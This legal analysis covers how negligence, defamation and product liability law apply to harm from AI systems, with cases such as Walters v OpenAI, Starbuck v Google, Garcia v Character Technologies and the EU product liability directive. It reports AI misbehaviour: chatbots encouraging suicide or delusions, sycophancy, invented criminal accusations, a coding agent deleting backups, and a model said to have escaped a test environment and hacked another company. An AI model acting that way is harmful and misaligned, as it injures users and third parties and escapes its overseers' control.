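Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about self-driving cars, warned that cases about automated systems would turn into costly arguments over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures". Ramakrishnan thinks this worry is overblown. In ordinary car cases, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the car model's accident record. When someone sues an employer for careless hiring or supervision, the court looks at training and past accidents, not how the employee's brain works. Similarly, jurors do not need to understand a network's weights to decide whether a company tested its chatbot on conversations about suicide, or how it responded to bad results.

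This answer works well when the alleged failure was in how people behaved. It works less well when the claimant says the developer should have used a different reward signal or filtered its training data differently. The jury then has to choose between experts who disagree about what the change would have done, and perhaps neither side has tested it.

Ramakrishnan would let some claimants avoid this argument through what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If a model encouraged a user to kill himself, for example, the jury could infer that the developer had been careless without further evidence of what it did wrong. The claimant would still have to prove causation. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, that violates society's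 clear expectations about safety, or that goes against the developer's specific intentions.

A definition based on the developer's intentions would cover much unintended behaviour, including errors that no amount of care could have removed. Even for shocking behaviour, the inference of negligence weakens as the model is used more. If the best possible safeguards let through one terrible answer in a hundred million, a service that gives a billion answers a day will produce ten of them. One such answer is therefore weak evidence that the developer was careless. The version that allows the inference without requiring it is better suited to this problem, because jurors can also consider how often the behaviour happened and reject the inference if it was very rare.

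### Would the precaution have worked?

The claimant must also prove causation by showing that the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. If the developer should have done more testing, the claimant has to show that the tests would have revealed the fault and led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Weil argues that this may be difficult with systems as opaque as modern AI models.

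American courts have relaxed the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a company fails to give a warning, for instance, courts may presume that the customer would have followed it. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed her twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeal court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, this can be enough to support a finding that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency towards people harmed by AI if they have strong evidence of carelessness.

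English courts have a narrower exception. In *Fairchild* (2002), scientists could not tell which of several employers had exposed a worker to the asbestos that caused his cancer, and the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury. The taskforce's statement suggests that in other cases a judge may view the claimant's evidence more generously if the defendant failed to keep relevant records. Experts could also run simulations with different inputs or guardrails, such as replaying the fatal conversation a thousand times with the missing filter switched on, which nobody can do with a human employee. This is possible only if someone has kept the conversation and the old version of the model, and for a hosted model the developer usually decides whether to keep them.

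### Can the developer blame the AI?

Another person's free decision may break the chain of causation, even when a defendant's carelessness contributed to the harm. This is another reason why the knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing. A developer might try to argue similarly that its agent, not the company, decided to delete the files.

The taskforce largely rejects this defence. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that such acts resemble human decisions, but with an AI system there may be no other person to hold responsible. This position and the taskforce's reluctance to impose duties on the makers of general-purpose models both depend on foreseeability, although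 they seem to conflict. The result will therefore depend on how broadly the court describes the "kind" of act and how much supervision the system should have had.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a response to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

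The law does not make developers strictly liable, so the claimant still has to prove a breach. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets the defendant show that someone else was at fault. The developer of the coding agent that deletes a user's backups can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the deletion, that the backups were already corrupt, or that the user had switched off the confirmation step.

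Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted" and says some developers had tried to use the defence it bars. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer answered a claim about dangerously misaligned behaviour by calling the behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. In every case, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. If that is typical, AB 316 will change the outcome of few cases. It stops developers from treating their models as separate wrongdoers, but they can still argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

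### Why keep a test based on care?

Many legal scholars would replace negligence with some form of strict liability for AI. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a general-purpose model benefits many people who do not pay its developer. A developer that has to pay for all the harm but cannot collect all the benefit will hold back useful features. He imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, asks how it would respond to a depressed person, learns the heights of nearby bridges and later kills himself. Strict liability would make the developer liable whatever precautions it had taken, which few people would want.

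Negligence also covers more situations than product liability, which generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution. It can cover cases where a thief steals a model's weights or a developer uses an unreleased model internally. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's systems. The duty to take reasonable care can still apply in such a case, even though nobody had bought the model.

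Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy is less convincing. He argues that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so strict liability gives it little reason to reduce the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Under negligence, extra care might let it escape liability altogether. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cause $200 billion of harm. Without safeguards the risk is 2%, and the developer can choose one of three safety programmes. The two right-hand columns below follow from his figures.

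| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected loss, if liable | Cost, if found careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the developer is always liable, so the basic programme costs it the least, at $60 million. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, negligence gives the developer a reason to choose that programme instead, because it can spend $50 million and owe nothing. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If the court requires it too, a developer that cares only about money will choose the basic programme and risk being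 sued, since that still costs $60 million rather than $200 million. In this example, negligence therefore improves on strict liability only if the court requires less care than the Hand formula does.

Ramakrishnan does not think any kind of liability is enough for risks on this scale. He wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' precautions before any harm occurs, partly because the prospect of being sued can discourage a company from investigating its own models.

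## Who is responsible for a false statement that a model invents?

A chatbot's developer knows that some answers will contain false claims about real people, but seldom knows which answers or which people. Engineers call such invented claims hallucinations. Someone whose reputation suffers would normally sue for defamation, a tort that courts developed for speakers and newspapers that chose their own words. When a chatbot generates an accusation about a crime that never happened, nobody has chosen the words, and none of the developer's staff see them before the user does. The developer could have trained the model differently or kept it off the market, but legal systems disagree about whether that makes the developer responsible for the statement.

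### Publication and fault

A defamation claimant must show that the defendant published the statement, which means communicating it to someone other than the person it describes. One reader can be enough, so a private conversation with a chatbot may count. The activist Robby Starbuck could not sue Google over answers that only he had seen, and in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026) the two sides argued at length about whether anyone else had received Google's answers about him.

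In the United States, the claimant must also prove fault. A private individual generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. At a newspaper, those people have usually read the article, but a developer's staff may know that their model gets one answer in a thousand wrong and still have no reason to suspect the particular answer in dispute.

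Under German law, compensation for a false statement requires intention or negligence, but a court can order a defendant to stop spreading the statement without finding any fault. A careful developer can therefore lose a case in Germany that it would win in America.

### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. He gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint and asked for a summary. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the link and had no information about the period in question. After more requests it produced a summary anyway, in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

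Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court at first let the case continue without explaining why. In May 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, counts three independent reasons for the ruling.

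The judge first held that the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had received repeated warnings about mistakes. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", according to the judge's finding, which Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

The judge also found neither negligence nor actual malice. According to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, the evidence showed that OpenAI led the industry in efforts to reduce hallucinations and took great trouble to warn users that they could still occur. The ABA Journal reports that Walters's lawyer appealed to what "a prudent man" would do, arguing in effect that such a person would not release a system that makes up accusations. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for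 operating ChatGPT at all, which is strict liability rather than negligence. On actual malice, Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. She also held that Walters could not recover any damages.

The judge was right that knowing a model makes mistakes is different from being careless about one of them. But leading the industry is only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though radios were not standard in the industry. A future claimant might do better by naming a narrower precaution. ChatGPT had already told Riehl that it could not open the complaint, so training it not to summarise documents it cannot open might have prevented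 the accusation with little effort.

### Whose statement is it?

In August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a German user on the social network X with a list of organisations that supposedly relied on state funding. The reply included the claim that Campact, a campaigning association, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly.

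In September 2025, the Hamburg regional court granted an interim injunction against xAI and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing to support the claim. The court held that the operator of the account had made Grok's words its own by presenting them on the account, even though an AI had written them. The order is only three pages long and xAI did not contest the facts, so it leaves open what xAI could have done to prevent the error.

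In May 2026, Munich's regional court gave a fuller judgment on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and unanswered complaints. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

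Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court replied that the overview was a new statement in its own words, and that Google had to answer for it because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. As with Stability AI's watermarks, control alone cannot explain the result. Google also controls the ranking of ordinary search results, which German courts treat as other people's content, but here its system composed the accusation. The court also gave a reason that does not depend on control. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never accused it of anything, so without a claim against Google it might have had no remedy. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal.

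English law might attribute the statement differently when a developer supplies a model to another business. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement says a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to a chatbot's users. If an airline puts a chatbot on its website and presents its answers as carrying the airline's authority, a court would probably treat the answers as the airline's. That analysis concerns the law of negligent misstatement, which protects people who rely on false information. For defamation, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce asks who "published" the output and suggests that liability could arise if a person reviewed it or if a business used AI to publish statements to the public. Grok's posts and Google's overviews seem to fit the second description. A private ChatGPT conversation fits it less well, so there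 is more room to argue about who published it.

### Do warnings protect the developer?

Disclaimers helped OpenAI in Georgia because they affected how Riehl would read the answer and because they counted as a form of care. Google now makes the first of these arguments in a case brought by James Keene, an author whom AI Overviews allegedly described as serving a life sentence. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports Google's claim that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not take the overviews as fact.

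This is harder to believe of people who search for a local company than of a journalist who has just seen the chatbot's message that it cannot read his document. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. If Wolf River can prove the customers' account, it will have direct evidence that readers believed the overview and acted on it.

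The company claims to have lost $24.7 million in 2024 alone. It sued in March 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled only on where the case would be heard, and sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had moved it to federal court too late, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

The German courts gave warnings little weight. LG Hamburg noted that Grok described its answers as based on facts, which would encourage users to trust them. In Munich, Google argued that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can check the links. LG München I compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which can defame someone even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

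That last point exposes a weakness in relying on general disclaimers. A developer wants users to trust an answer enough to use it, but in court the developer must argue that they did not trust it enough to believe the accusation. Readers cannot tell from a general warning which answers are wrong, and the warning does not protect the person accused, who never agreed to bear the risk. A specific warning, such as ChatGPT's message that it could not open the link, deserves more weight because it gives the reader a reason to doubt that particular answer.

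### What a complaint changes

Once the person concerned has reported a particular falsehood with evidence, the developer can no longer claim ignorance of it. The complaint gives the developer much of the knowledge that was missing in Walters's case. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can usually do something about the falsehood too.

The Munich publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar accusation, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court, LG München I, did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained. Google had received a complaint and could have compared the overview with the linked pages without contacting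 their authors, but it had not done so.

Starbuck relies on Google having had notice to show actual malice. He says he complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, was spreading falsehoods about him, and that a Google employee contacted him the same day. He then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His case concerns 22 statements from the following nine weeks, including accusations of rape, a conviction for violating a restraining order and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* puts his claim at $15 million and quotes Google's response that the problems mostly concerned Bard hallucinations it had "addressed in 2023", which does not explain the statements from 2025.

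In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. It held that the letters might have reached the people responsible for the outputs, and that those people might have been able to act but failed to. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but the court knew of no rule requiring him to do so at this stage. It distinguished *Walters* because the judge there had the evidence in front of her, and it put off deciding what effect Google's disclaimers had. Starbuck still has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

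Starbuck also relies on statements allegedly generated by Google's own AI, that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him and had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Calvert (2026) discusses this "sensational" theory of malice in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. The court allowed the theory because it had to assume in Starbuck's favour that the AI might be able to inspect its own design. The statements look like weak evidence, since a model that can invent a criminal record could also have invented these. The letters are more promising, although the court had not seen them.

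Even a detailed letter can report only the falsehoods a model has already produced. One of the last statements on Starbuck's list is that he shot a man in the leg, and an engineer who had read a complaint about invented sexual assaults would not have known to expect this. But the engineer would have had good reason to doubt anything the model said about Starbuck's supposed crimes. If the company did nothing, there is a strong argument that it was negligent. Reckless disregard of the truth is less certain, and may depend on what the responsible staff actually believed.

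Keene's case may test this further. A judge let part of it proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene now alleges false versions kept appearing until at least late that month, long after he had complained.

### The trouble with blocking a name

The simplest response to a complaint is to stop the model from mentioning the person. Blocking the name "Robby Starbuck" would have prevented any accusation that used it, but it would also have stopped Google's AI from describing his films, his politics, this lawsuit or anyone else with his name. If developers granted such blocks to everyone who asked, someone with a real fraud conviction could use one to hide it.

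A narrower filter could look for the name near words such as "sexual assault". It would miss an answer that described the same act in other words or used a pronoun instead of the name. One statement in Keene's complaint begins "He is serving a life sentence" and doesn't contain a name. The filter would also block a true report that Starbuck had sued Google over invented accusations of sexual assault, because it contains the same words as the lie.

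A second model that judges meaning rather than wording should catch more paraphrases, but it will also make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about someone in a month, and 100 of them repeat a reported falsehood. A checker that catches 95% of the false answers and wrongly blocks 2% of the others will stop 95 falsehoods and miss five, and it will also block 198 legitimate answers.

Checking claims against their sources does less unintended harm when there are sources to check. The Munich overview would have failed such a check. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports Wolf River's allegation that none of the linked sites mentioned a lawsuit, and if that is right, the overview about the attorney general would have failed too. A chatbot that answers from its training alone has no linked pages to compare, so it would have to search for support or decline to make the accusation.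 Google's later overview of the Munich publisher did better than either by telling readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company of a similar description.

Developers may still prefer that their models say nothing, because it is cheaper. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) predicts that liability will make AI search tools cautious and stop them from naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. This is only a forecast, but the incentive is real, because a company that Google's AI defames can sue, while a company left out of the answers loses customers and has no one to sue.

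The law can reduce this incentive by requiring a reasonable effort to prevent the reported falsehood and close variants of it, rather than a guarantee that it will never reappear. German law leaves some room for this. Courts there can grant an injunction against a defendant that was not at fault, but they fine the defendant for breaching it only if it was to blame for the breach. A developer that had built a good check and missed one unusual paraphrase could therefore defend itself.

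## When does unintended behaviour make a model a defective product?

A developer's design choices determine whether a chatbot checks its claims against sources or declines to summarise a page it cannot open. In product liability law, the lack of such a feature can itself be the basis of a claim, in principle without proof of carelessness. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the reasoning to *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which California's Supreme Court placed the cost of injuries from defective products on manufacturers rather than on people "powerless to protect themselves". But injury alone does not make a product defective. Courts often decide whether it was defective by considering how else the manufacturer could have designed it.

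### Manufacturing, design and warnings

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Its 1998 Restatement (Third) on product liability distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. A design defect is a fault that every unit shares. A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

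Claimants usually argue that a misbehaving model has a design defect, because copying software is so reliable that one copy is rarely worse than the rest. If a server loaded a corrupted file, that would be a manufacturing defect. Ordinary variation between copies' answers to the same prompt would not be a manufacturing defect, because every copy has the same odds of giving a bad answer.

Unintended behaviour is probably not a manufacturing defect, though a claimant might still argue that it is, using the developer's published account of how its model should behave as the blueprint. The developer would then be liable however careful it had been, and the claimant wouldn't have to describe a better design. But the rule on manufacturing defects covers units that turn out worse than the rest of the line, and OpenAI's goblins were in every copy of the model. The argument would also penalise developers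 for publishing high standards, because a company that published no goals would have nothing to depart from.

Warnings matter most when someone could have acted on them. A parent who knew that a companion app simulates romance might keep a child off it. A warning is less useful to someone already in crisis who trusts the chatbot more than its disclaimers.

### Expectations, or a better design

Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, from the Restatement (Second), a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test in section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The court weighs the injuries the alternative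 would prevent against its effects on cost, usefulness and other risks. A narrow exception covers products so dangerous and so useless that nobody should sell them, such as an exploding cigar.

This comparison is close to Judge Hand's formula, so a "strict" liability claim about a design can look much like a negligence claim. The main difference is that the court judges the product rather than the people who made it. The health chatbot that gives children adult doses fails the test because a simple filter would have caught the errors. The coding agent that deletes backups also fails because an instruction to ask first would have prevented the loss. The claimant does not have to show that the developer should have tested the agent with a full disk. The translation model that occasionally drops the word "not" probably passes, because every change its developer tried either failed or made other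 translations worse.

Some states, including California and Florida, where many of the chatbot cases are, do not require claimants to show an alternative design. In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court allowed claimants to win by showing either that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect or that its design caused the injury. If they show the latter, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Aubin v Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court refused to make an alternative design compulsory. In California, the translation model's developer would therefore have to defend the model's design, although its record of failed fixes would help.

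The consumer-expectations test lets claimants avoid a technical argument, but it works only if people have settled expectations. In *Soule v General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Most jurors would feel able to say that a chatbot should not encourage a child to kill himself, but few would know how often to expect a dosing error from a carefully designed medical chatbot.

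Miriam Buiten, a scholar of law and economics, adds that people may expect too much of AI because its mistakes differ from human ones. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky, which few drivers would have missed. Judging defects by public expectations is harsh on developers when those expectations are too high. It becomes lenient if they fall too low, so a product could become less "defective" as the public got used to its faults.

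### What a safer chatbot could look like

An alternative design for a chatbot could use different training, a filter, an age check or a rule for ending certain conversations, rather than a different model. Each of these options has its own drawbacks.

Different training addresses the cause of a behaviour such as sycophancy. If the April 2025 version of GPT-4o harmed someone, the claimant could point to the older version that OpenAI restored a few days later. That is unusually good evidence that an alternative was practicable, because OpenAI had already built it and released it to the public. It is less clear that the older version would have prevented the particular injury.

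A filter could detect talk of suicide and replace the model's answer with details of a crisis line, but it would sometimes interrupt a novelist or a nurse. An age check could keep children away from sexual role-play, but adults would have to hand over identity documents or accept a guess about their age that would sometimes be wrong. A chatbot could also end a conversation that has become dangerous. The family in *Raine v OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT failed to disengage, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. But cutting off a suicidal person without offering other help might also do harm, so the better design would probably include a way to reach a person.

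The National Law Review expects developers to object that nobody can trace a given answer to any particular piece of programming, so the usual design-defect analysis does not fit. This objection is fair against a claimant who says that training should have gone differently but cannot say how. It is much weaker when the claim concerns a missing age check, which is ordinary software that engineers can write and inspect. Section 2(b) also requires a claimant to show a better design, not to explain why the existing one produced a particular sentence. A claimant could do this by measuring how often each version of a model misbehaves, though that evidence is difficult to gather.

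### The ruling in Garcia

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play characters. Garcia alleges that he became addicted to it and killed himself in February 2024, moments after a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character asked him to "come home". In ruling on the defendants' motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that her allegations were true.

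The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. American courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products, and the judge cited earlier cases in which families failed to hold game makers liable for deaths. But she also cited a Florida decision about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of the app had distracted the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because the claim was not about any ideas the app expressed.

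Garcia's complaint objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also to the app's design. It alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting tools, offered no way to exclude indecent content, and imitated human habits such as pausing to "type". The judge held that Character A.I. was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

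That line is easy to apply to an age check but hard to apply to training. A court can separate a printed book's toxic binding from its dangerous ideas because the printer chose the glue and the author chose the words, but a chatbot's design generates its words. If a claimant's proposed alternative design is a model trained not to encourage suicide, the complaint is about both design and content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other courts accept that reasoning, most chatbot conversations would fall within product liability. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. If another court did treat it as protected speech, claims about a model's words could become much harder to win.

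Control mattered to Garcia's separate negligence claim. In Florida, someone who takes custody of another person, as a hospital does, can have a duty to prevent that person's suicide. Garcia accepted that the company never had physical control of her son, and relied instead on its control of the app. The judge noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this, but found a duty on the different ground that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. The judge also let the failure-to-warn claim continue, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

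The parties settled before any court decided whether the app was defective. Mondaq says it is still unsettled after the ruling whether a chatbot is a product, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the case as extending courts' reasoning about social media to chatbots. The judge answered the question for the claims before her, but her decision does not bind other courts and rests on unproven facts. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that early successes of this kind may give claimants false hope.

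### What claimants and states allege against OpenAI

In February 2026 a California judge ordered *Raine* and a group of similar suits to proceed together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026). The National Law Review counts twelve cases. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI rushed a "sycophantic design" to market without adequate testing or safety features. Grouping the cases avoids duplicated work and is not a finding that the allegations are true. According to Mondaq, the court had not yet ruled in *Raine* on duty, defect or causation in early 2026.

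Claimants usually plead several theories at once. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026) includes claims of strict liability for a design defect, strict liability for failure to warn and three kinds of negligence. Pleading negligence as well protects the claimant if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, because negligence claims do not require a product.

Some claims concern people who never used the chatbot. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself. The suits allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In a procedural decision, a federal judge has let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state case. California allows bystanders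 to sue over defective products, so Adams's estate does not have to show that she was a customer. It still has to prove that the design caused her death, and OpenAI can argue that her son's own decision caused it.

OpenAI takes a similar position on the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This is a reasonable answer to a claim that OpenAI should have called the police about one user, but a less complete answer to a claim about the model's design, where the relevant risk is how the model tends to respond when any user describes violent plans.

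The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that Florida calls ChatGPT a defective product.

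On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. As Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI responds that its version for teenagers has safeguards against self-harm and sexual content, and that it reminds users to take breaks.

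A consumer protection claim depends largely on whether the company treated or informed its customers unfairly, so the states may not have to prove that a better design existed. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT, as well as penalties and damages. If the states win, a judge would have to decide which changes OpenAI could make, so alternative designs could still become important. Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their developers can show that the models are aligned with human values, which goes far beyond the usual remedy for a defective product.

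Congress could replace some of this uncertainty with a single rule. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm from defective ones. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### The European directive

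The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A model already on sale by that date could probably come under the new rules if an update or continued learning changed it substantially, because the directive treats such a product as essentially new. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

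Under the directive, information such as the contents of an e-book is not a product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's advice is information too. The better view is that the product is the software that generated the advice, but European courts may have to make the same difficult distinction as the judge in *Garcia*.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers the expectations of the public at large, the needs of the intended users, and foreseeable misuse, including the way children behave. The claimant does not have to produce an alternative design, and a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing every danger in a warning. But a better version released later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

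Courts must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not escape liability for harmful behaviour just because its design allowed the product to start behaving unexpectedly. The preamble guides interpretation and does not create a separate rule, so the product must still be defective. But it makes it hard for a developer to argue that it is not responsible because nobody programmed the behaviour.

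#### Control after release

Under the directive, a manufacturer has "manufacturer's control" if it carries out, authorises or consents to a change in the product or the addition of a component, or if it can supply software updates, either itself or through someone else. A developer therefore remains in control of a hosted model for as long as it can update the model, even if nobody knows what update would fix a particular fault. This is a looser requirement than controllability, which depends on how far the developer could have reduced the behaviour.

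A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, whether that is software, a connected digital service, a substantial modification or a lack of updates needed for safety.

Suppose a developer launches a companion chatbot in January 2027. In March it installs an update that makes the chatbot encourage users' delusions, and in April a user comes to harm. The developer cannot defend itself by proving that the January version was safe. That defence would also be unavailable if the chatbot had become dangerous because the developer did not supply a necessary security update. The preamble says that the directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a developer that withholds one may be liable for the resulting harm.

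An open-weight developer's position is less certain. It can publish a corrected version, which seems to count as being able to supply updates, but it cannot install that version on other people's computers. The preamble would excuse a manufacturer when a product's owner fails to install a safety update. An open-weight developer with a commercial business might therefore have to offer a fix without being liable for every copy that isn't updated.

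#### A defect that nobody could have found

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew. The preamble refers to the whole period of the manufacturer's control, which suggests that the developer of a hosted model must keep up with research after release. Member states can limit or exclude this defence in some circumstances.

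The defence covers only defects that nobody could discover, so it does not apply to a known defect, even one that nobody can fix. The translation model's developer has measured the model's error rate, so it cannot use the defence, however hard it tried to lower that rate. It would have to argue that people are not entitled to expect a translation tool that never makes this mistake. The coding agent's developer could not use the defence either, because an afternoon of testing would have revealed the problem.

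#### Help with proof

A claimant who presents a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer, as long as the request is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. For example, a family with a disturbing chat log could ask for the developer's tests on similar conversations. If the developer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

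The court makes the same presumption if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A chatbot telling a child to die might also count, but months of excessive flattery probably would not.

A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The European Union's text mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity. Claimants can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The developer can rebut each presumption with evidence, so its test records and old model versions may help it as much as they help the claimant.

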